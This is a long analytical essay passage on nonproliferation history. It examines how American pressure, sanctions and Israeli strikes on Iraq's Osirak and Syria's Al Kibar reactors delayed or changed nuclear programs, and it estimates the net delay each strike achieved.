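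Taiwan's leaders showed little sign of changing their minds in the decade between the two rounds of American pressure. The Chinese threat remained, the American guarantee got weaker, and the work resumed. The first round gained about ten years, during which the CIA kept a source inside the program, and the second round ended the program. Chiang's death may have helped, since a new president could close the program without admitting that he had broken his own word. But Taiwan would probably have had to yield to the Americans anyway. The Taipei Times (1999) reported that experts still thought Taiwan could build a bomb quickly, possibly within a year.

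### Libya's failing program

Muammar Gaddafi seized power in Libya in 1969 and sought nuclear weapons for much of the next three decades. For most of that time, outsiders had little need to slow him down because Libya had few trained engineers and weak state institutions, which Gaddafi weakened further. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer contrasts Libya, which dismantled "its failing program", with Iraq, whose program was close to a breakthrough when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it.

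In the 1990s Libya tried to get around these problems by buying centrifuges from the network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had led his own country's enrichment program and then sold the technology abroad. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a design related to Iran's IR-2m. At 5 SWU a year each, they could enrich enough natural uranium for about ten bombs a year. Libya received only parts of the order and never got a working plant from it. But the purchase shows that a long delay estimated from a state's own engineering ability can quickly become unreliable if the state can buy technology from abroad.

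Libyan officials approached Britain in March 2003, just before the United States invaded Iraq. That October, during secret talks, Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On December 19 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Inspectors then visited ten previously secret sites, and officials removed 55,000 pounds of documents and equipment, according to Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*.

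President George W. Bush presented Libya's decision as a result of the overthrow of Saddam Hussein. Flynt Leverett, who had been involved in the negotiations as a State Department official, disputed this in *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb* (2004). He thought pressure had worked only because Washington also made clear what Libya would gain. Discussions about lifting sanctions had started before Bush took office, which supports Leverett's view. But the timing of Libya's approach suggests that the war at least sped up the decision, and the captured ship must have shown Gaddafi how much foreign intelligence services knew.

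Gaddafi's aims had changed too. He wanted to end Libya's isolation, and after three decades of failure the program was useful to him only as something to trade. Delay came closer to causing the reversal in Libya than in South Korea or Taiwan. But Libya had mostly caused the delay itself, and Gaddafi hadn't given up entirely even in 2003, since parts were still on their way while his officials negotiated.

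### Were these states just easy to stop?

In *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite reviews many such cases to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. He gives most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that discouraged proliferation. He also warns against dividing states neatly into those that want a bomb and those that have given it up. Many practice what he calls "nuclear hedging", keeping the option to build a bomb fairly quickly without deciding to do so. South Korea after 1976 and Taiwan in the 1980s both fit this description. A count of reversals therefore includes both states that lost interest and states that only moved further from a bomb.

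Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) likewise explains reversal mainly by what outsiders do, especially when they combine rewards for stopping with threats of punishment for continuing. Libya and South Korea both fit this well. The same officials who threatened South Korea's reactor loan also offered it nuclear cooperation and renewed their promises to defend it.

However, outsiders could apply this treatment so firmly because South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for protection, reactors and credit, and neither could hide much from it. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Burr (2007) called the Taiwan campaign a success but found little in it to suggest that Washington would quickly succeed with Iran.

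In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller used data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and a separate set of American sanctions cases. He found that sanctions since the late 1970s had generally failed to stop programs already under way, but had deterred states from starting them. Governments that depend on the United States now expect to be punished for starting a program, so they don't. Those that do start have little to lose, so Washington ends up imposing sanctions on the states least likely to give in. If Miller is right, South Korea and Taiwan are poor guides to later cases, because a similar state today would probably have no program to delay.

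France was also selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant in the mid-1970s, and that sale too collapsed under American pressure. But India, Pakistan's main enemy, had just tested a nuclear device, and Pakistan had no American army on its soil to reassure it. It turned to enriching uranium with centrifuges, using designs that Khan had brought from the Netherlands, and tested its own weapons in 1998. Losing the French plants delayed both countries, but only South Korea changed course, because of what else the United States could offer it or take away.

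Bad management may also explain some of the delays and failures. Jacques Hymans argued in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that at least half of the weapons projects launched since 1970 had definitively failed, and that most of the successes had taken far longer than planned. He mainly blamed leaders who interfere with their scientists instead of letting them work as professionals. Braut-Hegghammer's research on Iraq and Libya similarly traces much of the trouble in their programs to how the regimes ran the state.

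If this is right, bad management explains some of the apparent link between delay and reversal. A badly run program is slow, and it is easy to abandon because it produces so little. Outsiders who slow down a well-run program don't make it easier to abandon, so they shouldn't expect its leaders to give up at the rate that Libya's history might suggest. The yearly chance of reversal used in the earlier arithmetic would be lower for the programs that governments most want to delay.

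### What other governments said about Libya

Before 2011 one could argue that disarmament had made Libya safer. *Relinquished Nuclear Powers* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2013) quotes one such argument, that the bomb had been a danger to the country and "today the whole world will defend Libya". In March 2011, during an uprising against Gaddafi, NATO countries began bombing his forces. Rebels killed him that October.

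Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Iran would not follow Libya's path and had increased its nuclear efforts instead, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons From Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. In 2016 North Korea's state news agency claimed that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi "could not escape the fate of destruction" after giving up their nuclear programs.

Both governments had reason to say this whether or not they believed it. North Korea had already tested two bombs by 2011, and Iran had been enriching uranium for years, so Libya's fate cannot explain why either started. Gaddafi's unfinished program could have protected him only if he had continued it and it had succeeded in the eight years after 2003. But his example makes a later bargain harder to reach. A state that disarms has to trust stronger countries not to take advantage of its weakness, and the United States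 and Britain, which had made the deal with Gaddafi, both took part in the bombing.

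## The 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a large research reactor. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before it had begun operating. Supporters of preventive strikes have cited the raid for decades as the case in which bombing worked, but several scholars who have studied Iraq's program think it led Saddam Hussein to start a serious nuclear weapons program.

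### The reactor and the attempts to stop it

*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 but was considering nuclear weapons by 1971 because it feared that Israel had them. Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused and instead sold it a 70-megawatt research reactor that sat in a pool of ordinary water and was much less suited to making plutonium. The sale included a smaller reactor, and the pair became known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

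Israel tried to persuade France to drop the project and also tried sabotage. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a plant in southern France, damaging the two reactor cores meant for Iraq. Israelis may also have killed an Egyptian and two Iraqi engineers who worked on the program. France went ahead with the reactor anyway.

Iran made the next attempt. On September 30, 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq war, two Iranian Phantom jets bombed Osirak but caused only light damage, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*. Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors away for a few months, saying the building was unsafe.

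That December the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, told Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, that Washington was pressing France and Italy to reconsider their nuclear cooperation with Iraq. He also warned Begin that "precipitate action" would damage the prospects for peace in the region, according to a National Security Archive briefing republished as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*. Begin did not wait for the diplomacy to work, and on June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed the reactor in less than two minutes and returned without losses. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued that it had to strike before the reactor started up because destroying a running reactor could cause a meltdown.

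The CIA reported in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the strike had destroyed the reactor's containment vessel and control room but had done little or no damage to many underground components. It thought France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years. Iraq also kept about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium that France had shipped as fuel in 1980, and laboratories that Italy had built for making fuel and handling radioactive material.

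### What Osirak could have produced

Governments disagreed widely about how much plutonium Iraq could have made in the reactor. Reiter collects four estimates, and the last column divides them into the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg:

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | about 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg | 4 years |
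| France | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 1 year |

These times assume that the reactor runs steadily and that nobody interferes. They also leave out reprocessing and weaponization.

Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how Iraq would have used the reactor. For its figure of 1 kg, the CIA assumed only a modest change to the reactor's normal operation. The agency thought a more extensive modification might have raised output to 10 kg a year, but strongly believed that Iraq could not have hidden it from the IAEA or the French. The Israeli figure is therefore physically plausible, but only if Iraq could have made the larger modification and kept the reactor running for a year afterwards.

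Iraq could also have tried to use the reactor's fuel directly, since France had supplied uranium enriched to 93%. The 12 kg already in Iraq contained about 11 kg of U-235, less than half of a significant quantity (25 kg). A second load of the same size would have brought the total to about 22 kg, close to a significant quantity.

France had developed a replacement fuel, Caramel, with only 7% U-235. Iraq had refused it, and France had at first kept to the original contract because Caramel was not yet commercially available. Six months after the strike, France decided to supply any rebuilt reactor only with Caramel. Some experts have credited the strike with this decision, but Reiter found no solid evidence that it was the cause. François Mitterrand had become president of France a few weeks before the strike. He favored tighter nuclear export controls than his predecessors and might have insisted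 on Caramel anyway.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and France had the right to keep them there until 1989. IAEA inspectors were due to visit once or twice a month, probably with cameras running between visits. Reiter calculates that getting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool. The CIA estimated that Iraq would also have needed six core loads of fuel instead of the usual three or four, an increase that France, as the supplier, could hardly have missed.

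After the strike, critics including Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that inspections would probably have failed. They said Iraq could have shut the inspectors out on a pretext, as it had in 1980, or done the work between their visits. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on site during the 1980 closure, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Reiter's argument is strong if Iraq meant to divert material slowly and secretly, but weaker if it was willing to defy its suppliers openly. Iraq could have expelled the French, which would have ended its future fuel supply but left it with the material it already had. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, thought such an attempt would have failed because Iraq had too little fuel on hand. Osirak was therefore a poor source of material for an arsenal, although Iraq might have used it to try for a single bomb.

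Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the program's history in *Revisiting Osirak*. In a summary of her findings for the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she concluded that Iraq wanted Osirak for the experience it would need if it ever acquired a better reactor outside safeguards, and did not intend to produce plutonium for a bomb there. If so, Israel correctly linked Osirak to Iraq's desire for a bomb but was wrong about how soon the reactor could lead to one.

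### What Saddam did next

Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Saddam brought him back to the program in September 1981. According to Jafar's memoir, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent, and that the goal was now to build one in secret.

Jafar persuaded Saddam Hussein to stay in the NPT. Leaving would have looked like a confession, but if Iraq stayed, it could let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins while it worked elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise industrial sites, according to a former UN weapons inspector cited by Reiter. Iraq pursued several ways of enriching uranium, including electromagnetic separation and later gas centrifuges. In 1985, after France had declined to rebuild Osirak, Iraq also began planning a secret plutonium reactor,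 but abandoned the project around 1988, before it got beyond theoretical studies.

The sources disagree on when the weapons program started. Jafar's return suggests September 1981. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, the American investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, which said that the strike and the failure to replace the reactor had pushed Iraq into a more secret enrichment program "by the mid-1980s". According to David Albright's history of the program on exportcontrols.info, Iraq said it formally decided to build nuclear weapons only in 1988. The later dates make it more plausible that other causes, such as the long war with Iran, contributed.

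In August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch wrote that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have "heightened Iraq's interest" in eventually getting a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Two years after the strike, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq, although by Jafar's account the secret work was then well into its second year.

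### Where the figure of 7,000 scientists comes from

Many accounts of the strike use the same comparison to show how Iraq's nuclear program grew. Reiter writes that it went from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The political scientist Colin Kahl later cited Reiter on this growth, in an argument quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012).

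Reiter's note for the sentence cites Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist who had defected. In the transcript, CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003), Hamza says that 400 "scientists and technologists" were running the program when Israel attacked, and that "we became 7,000 with a $10 billion investment". He does not say how long this took or whether all 7,000 were scientists. Iraq had already invested the $400 million, apparently in the French reactor and the related Italian plants. Reiter elsewhere treats the sums as budgets and says that they and the staff grew about fifteenfold, but Hamza gave no yearly budget for either period.

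Hamza is also a disputed witness. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar" and said some of his documents were fakes. Khadduri and the former inspector Scott Ritter said Hamza had done little weapons research. Albright, who had written an article with Hamza, came to think he exaggerated his experiences, although two former senior US officials defended him. Reiter reports all this in a note.

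Hamza's later testimony gives more reason for caution. In 2002 he told the US Senate that Iraq was in the final stages of creating a program to enrich uranium for bombs (Los Angeles Times, *Scientist Warns of Iraq's Nuclear Gains*, 2002), but Iraq had no nuclear weapons program when the United States invaded the next year. He was arguing for that invasion in the CNN interview, and his claim of a huge secret program helped his case.

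The program certainly grew. Jafar's return and the enrichment work that inspectors later found are known from sources other than Hamza, and Khadduri also recalled that the scientists had "unlimited resources" after the attack. But the 17-fold increase in staff and 25-fold increase in money are a poor basis for calculating how much faster Iraq worked, because they compare different kinds of money and perhaps different kinds of staff. Iraq also needed many more people for enrichment than for running a reactor that France had built.

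Hamza also provides evidence for the other side, since Reiter relies on his memoir for the claim that Saddam directly ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. If Saddam gave that order, the strike expanded an existing weapons program. Khadduri claimed that the program began only after the attack, which Reiter considers an overstatement.

### How close Iraq was in 1991

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000. Jafar thought the plant would be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough uranium for one bomb and could then make about 10 kg of enriched uranium a year. Albright estimated that the centrifuges and the electromagnetic program together would produce enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 and reach an output of 55 kg a year by 1997.

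The invasion led Saddam to order a faster route to a bomb. Iraq would take the reactor fuel it held under safeguards, enrich part of it further with about 50 centrifuges, and make a single bomb. Almost half of this fuel was the 12 kg from France, which had come with the reactor that Israel destroyed. The rest was 14 kg of uranium enriched to 80%. Together they contained about 22 kg of U-235, slightly less than one significant quantity.

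Some UN inspectors thought this crash program could have produced a device by mid-1991. Reiter considers that too early, since Iraq had not yet built the centrifuges, made the gas they needed or solved several weapon design problems. Only the most alarming estimate supports the common description of Iraq in 1991 as "within a year of a bomb". Without the crash program, Iraq was two to four years from having the material for a bomb.

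### Success, failure or a mixture

According to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Israel claimed that the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it might have been 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the staff of the US National Security Council, argued more cautiously that the strike only delayed Saddam, but long enough to keep him from having a bomb in the war with Iran or the Gulf War, and that inspections after 1991 made the result permanent.

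Jeremy Tamsett argued in 2004 that the strike might have delayed an Iraqi bomb by forcing Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was too hard for it, and by drawing attention to Iraq's purchases. But Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. Reiter also points out that Iraq could still buy sensitive equipment abroad in the 1980s, above all centrifuge technology from West Germany.

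Reiter concludes that the strike gained little or no time and may have accelerated the program. Richard Betts of Columbia University agreed, writing in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006) that there was "no evidence" of any delay. Reiter argues that inspectors would have blocked plutonium production at Osirak, and that unsolved problems of weapon design would have kept Iraq from a bomb in 1991 whatever material it had. If he is right, the strike did not bring the benefit Pollack describes, because the United States would have faced a non-nuclear Iraq anyway. But "no evidence" is too strong. Enrichment took Iraq years of extra work, although this delayed a bomb only if Iraq would have made better use of those years without the strike.

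Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of each argument. She found that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist" but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. She describes political support for a weapon before the raid as "inconsistent at best", a phrase quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. After the raid, Iraq worked toward a bomb much more deliberately and, despite gross inefficiency, was on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later. Her verdict is the most convincing because it explains both why the program grew and why it still took so long.

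Later research complicates her account without overturning it. Uri Sadot's *Osirak and the Counter-Proliferation Puzzle* (2016) considers the strike's effect on Iraq's foreign suppliers as well as the bomb damage. France never rebuilt the reactor. Iraq's Western partners also became more aware of the risk of helping it, but in 1983 the CIA attributed this to Saddam's public appeal, soon after the raid, for other countries to help the Arabs acquire nuclear weapons. The agency still expected France and Italy to honor existing contracts, partly because Iraq sold oil and bought arms. The war with Iran, the new French government and American pressure also made suppliers more cautious. The strike probably helped to cut off Iraq's supply of reactors, which are large and easy to notice, but did much less to stop the trade in smaller equipment for enrichment.

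Hal Brands and David Palkki's study of captured Iraqi records, *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), found that Saddam had wanted nuclear weapons since before the strike, to cancel out Israel's arsenal so that Arab armies could fight a long conventional war for territory. The raid cannot have created this ambition, but it may have turned it into an organized project, which would reconcile their findings with Braut-Hegghammer's.

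### Calculating the net delay

The net-delay formula used earlier is D − (1 − r) × T. The CIA estimated that rebuilding the reactor would take one to three years, which gives D, the time lost. Some estimates in 1981 put Iraq five to ten years from a bomb, so T, the time the program still needed, could be ten years.

- **Low case:** D is one year and extra effort cuts the remaining work by 30% (r = 0.7). The net delay is 1 − 3, or minus two years.
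- **High case:** D is three years and Iraq works no harder than before (r = 1). The net delay is three years.

Both cases assume that Iraq rebuilds what it lost. It actually changed to a slower technology, so the true D was larger, and nobody can separate that loss from the gain due to extra effort. The calculation doesn't require separating them. Rearranged, the formula is (D + r × T) − T, and the part in brackets is simply the time Iraq needed after the strike. On Jafar's and Albright's dates, Iraq would have had its first bomb's worth of uranium between 1993 and 1995, or 12 to 14 years after the raid. The net delay is that period minus T:

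| What Iraq would have done without the strike | T | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Got a bomb in 1983, as the most alarming estimates of 1981 implied | 2 years | 10 to 12 years |
| Got a bomb in 1986 | 5 years | 7 to 9 years |
| Got a bomb in 1991 | 10 years | 2 to 4 years |
| Found Osirak useless under inspection, and started the same secret program in 1986 | 17 to 19 years | minus 5 years |

The last row is hypothetical, and its projected dates could be too early, since the program often missed its goals. If Iraq had needed longer than Jafar and Albright thought, every net delay measured from a fixed date for the bomb would be larger.

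Israel's claim that the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb by at least a decade holds only if Iraq would otherwise have had one by about 1985. That is very unlikely given estimates of Osirak's output, the French presence and the state of Iraq's weapon design. At the CIA's estimated rate of 1 kg of plutonium a year, Iraq would not have produced a significant quantity until 1989, even if it had started immediately and gone undetected. The strike's effect could therefore plausibly range from delaying a bomb by a few years to bringing it forward by several.

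Whether the strike delayed or hastened an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam would have done with a working Osirak under inspection. If he would soon have started a secret program anyway, the strike advanced it only slightly, and the loss of the reactor may have caused a small net delay. If he would have let the work drift through the war with Iran, the strike brought Iraq closer to a bomb. Brands and Palkki's evidence of a lasting ambition supports the first possibility, while Braut-Hegghammer's evidence of a program that was "both directionless and disorganized", as Fields quotes her, supports the second.

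### How outsiders used the time

Other governments did little with whatever time the raid gained. Braut-Hegghammer warns in her Belfer Center summary that a strike can create "a false sense of security", and Iraq in the 1980s is a clear example. Inspectors kept visiting the sites Iraq had declared while Iraq built others they didn't know about.

Saddam ended this period himself by invading Kuwait. The American-led coalition that drove him out in 1991 also bombed his nuclear plants. Some escaped damage, partly because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. An enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah was still largely intact two years later, when the US Navy fired cruise missiles at it. Inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council uncovered most of the program. They found an enrichment effort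 that was expected to produce large amounts of weapons-usable uranium by the mid-1990s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*.

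## The 2007 strike on Syria's Al Kibar reactor

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a nearly finished reactor at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. Iraq had responded to the loss of its Osirak reactor by starting a secret weapons program in earnest, but nobody has found evidence that Syria tried again. Al Kibar is therefore a stronger example for supporters of preventive strikes than Osirak, although it is hard to say how much the strike had to do with the lack of a known second attempt.

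### How American intelligence identified the reactor

US officials described the discovery to reporters in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (April 2008). They believed that North Korean nuclear specialists began working with senior Syrian officials around 1997, when Hafez al-Assad still ruled. By 2003 analysts judged that the work was probably nuclear but didn't know where it was. In 2005 new information pointed to the Deir ez-Zor region, and analysts searching satellite images found a large building in a canyon near the Euphrates.

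The building was hard to identify from above. It had no heavy electrical supply, large ventilation system or visible cooling system, and Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof that hid an outline much like that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon.

The proof came in spring 2007, when US intelligence acquired dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building over several years. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images. The officials would not say who had obtained the photographs, though later press accounts credited Israel's Mossad. The photographs showed a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core, similar in size to the small one at Yongbyon. Only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. The building had no equipment for generating electricity, and Syria already had facilities better suited to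 research. The officials thought North Korea had helped for cash, and they rejected the idea that it wanted the plutonium for itself.

Syria probably began construction in 2001, about six years before outsiders knew what it was building. By early August 2007 it had finished the pump house and the pipeline to the river. US analysts then assumed that the reactor could start at any time, although they thought it more likely that it would first need weeks or months of testing. Because other governments had detected the reactor so late, they had only a few months to decide and respond.

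### Diplomacy or force

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Vice President Dick Cheney also argued for an American strike, and wrote in his memoir that no other adviser in the room supported him. Bush had no doubt that the US Air Force could destroy the building. But he wrote in his memoir, in a passage Fuhrmann quotes, that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback".

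The available intelligence made a public justification difficult. The officials at the 2008 briefing said they had given Bush four judgments, with different levels of confidence:

| Judgment | Confidence before the strike | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a reactor | High | Photographs of the interior, matched to satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High | A decade of contacts and visits |
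| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium | The design, purchases of equipment and a cargo shipment |
| The reactor was meant for a weapons program | Low | No other sensible use for the plutonium |

The analysts believed the last judgment but had low confidence in it because they had not detected the other parts of a weapons program. They saw no reprocessing plant near Al Kibar and could not tell reporters where Syria would get its uranium. One official conceded that the reactor made no sense without reprocessing. Bush had good reason to want firmer evidence, because the United States had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that did not exist.

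The Bush administration considered using diplomacy and a threat of force to make Syria dismantle the reactor or disable it permanently before it operated. This might have worked, since Syria was weak and could hardly have explained the building away. It would also have let inspectors examine an intact reactor. But a public demand would have told Assad that others knew about the reactor, which was perhaps weeks from starting. If he had stalled long enough to load the fuel and start it, an attack would have risked spreading radioactive material. Israel had made the same argument for striking Osirak before it started.

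Israel regarded a Syrian bomb as a threat to its existence and decided to act alone. The US officials said Israel had neither asked for nor received a "green light". They acknowledged exchanging intelligence with Israel but denied helping it target the building.

### Seven months of silence

At first, neither Israel nor the United States announced what had happened. The Bush administration briefed 22 members of Congress that autumn but told the public nothing until April 2008, because it feared that public confirmation would put Assad under great pressure to retaliate. According to The Washington Times (2008), the delay was meant to give Damascus "breathing room", and leading members of Congress criticized the secrecy. Israel's military acknowledged the strike only in March 2018, when it released footage of the attack and Israeli ministers presented it as a warning to Iran.

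Assad used the silence to hide the evidence. Syrian crews worked at night and under tarpaulins to remove equipment, blew up the rest of the building on October 10, and covered the remains with earth. Syria then put up a new building on the site and denied that Israel had hit a nuclear facility.

Washington had hoped that Syria would not retaliate, and it did not. Official silence about the raid probably helped, because it let Assad treat the raid as a minor incident, but he also had little chance of winning a war with Israel. Other governments made restraint easier for him by saying little. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned the strike, which led some observers to suspect that they secretly welcomed it.

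### What inspectors found

The IAEA visited the site in June 2008 and found particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria claimed that they came from Israel's bombs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. Syria had also tried to buy pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite, a mineral that can be added to concrete to block radiation. It said the items were for civilian, non-nuclear purposes. The IAEA (2010) reported to its board that they could also have supported the construction of a reactor, and that Syria's account of the barite conflicted with other information.

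After that first visit, Syria refused to discuss the site substantively. The IAEA nevertheless concluded in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (May 2011) that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. That June, the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. The agency took about three years to reach its conclusion, partly because Syria would not cooperate and partly because the strike and the cleanup had destroyed much of the evidence.

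Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors excavate. In August 2026 the inspectors confirmed that the cooling system they uncovered was consistent with a reactor's, according to the Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*. The IAEA also linked three other locations to Al Kibar. Syria had used one for uranium conversion or making fuel, and had planned to use another for reprocessing.

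The new government had also told the IAEA in July 2026 about a site that Syria had never declared. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. Some 55 tonnes of it was in 8,808 fuel rods, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's report *تقرير سري لـ«الذرية»: بنية دير الزور السورية تتوافق مع مفاعل نووي*. North Korea's similar reactor at Yongbyon held about 8,000 rods, so Syria probably had a complete first load of fuel.

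These findings fill two of the gaps that had kept American confidence low in 2007. Syria had a source of fuel, which the IAEA says was made in the country, and it had plans for reprocessing. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as saying the reactor's design was "very efficient" at producing material for weapons. The published accounts of the IAEA's report mention no work on weapon design, so it is unclear how soon Syria could have turned plutonium into a bomb.

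On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board declared that Syria was no longer in breach. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reported that no member objected. The uranium is under IAEA oversight, and Syria says it will stay in the country.

That outcome followed months of tension over material left over from a program that Israel had supposedly ended in 2007. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *US brokers deal for atomic agency to remove ‘dirty bomb’ material*, Israel had threatened to bomb a storage site known as Site 99, apparently the one Syria later declared. When American officials raised the matter, the new Syrian officials did not know the site existed. The US then persuaded Israel to wait while American officials arranged for the IAEA to deal with the material.

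### Why Syria did not rebuild

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) argue in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that strikes had a better chance of succeeding against Iraq and Syria than they would against Iran, because both Arab countries had concentrated their facilities in one place, relied on foreign suppliers, and lacked the skilled people to rebuild quickly.

Syria's reliance on a single site explains why one raid was enough to stop it from producing plutonium. That reliance is a poor explanation for what Syria did afterwards, since Iraq also lost its main facility in one raid but started again elsewhere. Discoveries in 2026 weaken the explanation further. Syria's fuel and several research and storage sites survived the strike, though the sites then stood mostly idle, according to Newsbomb's *Site 99*, a summary of Axios reporting. Syria therefore still had part of what it needed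 for a second attempt.

Syria no longer had a reactor and needed North Korea to build another. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that a strike can make suppliers wary of a program, as happened with France after Osirak. North Korea had less of a reputation to protect than France, and US officials thought its advisers had probably helped Syria assess the damage. It may well have been willing to sell again. But both countries now knew that foreign intelligence services had photographs from inside their last secret project, and had to expect that someone would notice another. Fear of a second strike is at least as plausible a reason for Syria's not rebuilding as the loss of its supplier.

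Syria depended on North Korea because it had too few trained staff to do without a supplier. When France would not rebuild Iraq's reactor, Iraq had physicists and engineers who could attempt enrichment at home. Syria had no comparable group that outsiders know of. The fuel plant suggests that Syria had more capability than outsiders assumed in 2008, unless North Koreans ran it.

Israel's silence about the strike explains why no war followed better than it explains why Syria did not start a new program. Israel's public destruction of Osirak humiliated Saddam Hussein and may have made him more determined, while Assad could pretend that he had lost nothing important. But a leader who wanted a bomb could have resumed the work in secret even without a public humiliation. Assad's denials may have mattered more, because he could not openly order a replacement for a reactor that he said had never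 existed. From 2008, inspectors were also asking him about it.

The civil war began in 2011, about three and a half years after the strike, so it cannot explain the first years of inactivity, but it probably explains why the interruption became permanent. If Syria had started a second reactor immediately and again taken six years, it would have finished in late 2013, when the government was fighting for survival and had lost control of much of the country.

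The evidence therefore rules out the war as the original cause and makes the single site look less important than it did in 2012. It does not show how much the lack of experts, the exposure of the North Korean connection and the fear of another attack each mattered, because all three pushed Assad in the same direction at the same time. Comparing Syria with Iraq does not help much, since the two countries differed in all these respects. Syrian records might settle the question by showing whether Assad asked North Korea for another reactor. If he asked and North Korea refused, the supplier was decisive, but if he never asked, he was probably deterred or had lost interest.

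Even the claim that no new program followed needs some caution. Inspectors missed tonnes of reactor fuel that Syria hid for almost two decades, so they could have missed smaller activities too. Assad might have kept the fuel to preserve the option of a bomb, or because he had no way to get rid of it without admitting what he had built.

### How much time the strike gained

The net-delay formula gives a rough estimate that doesn't depend on the civil war. If the Syrian reactor performed like Yongbyon's, it would have made about 5 kg of plutonium a year, reaching one significant quantity (8 kg) in about 19 months. With start-up and reprocessing included, the time the program still needed (T) might have been three years. If Syria had to build a new reactor at the same pace, the time lost (D) was about six years. Even if extra effort had halved the remaining work (r = 0.5), the net delay would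 have been 6 − 0.5 × 3, or 4.5 years.

Experience from the first reactor might have reduced D to four years, but the net delay would still be two and a half years. The result is more favorable than for Osirak because Syria was closer to producing plutonium, so it had less remaining work to speed up. T could be longer, since nobody knows how far Syria had got with reprocessing. But with D at six years, the net delay stays positive unless T is more than 12 years or Syria could have worked more than twice as fast.

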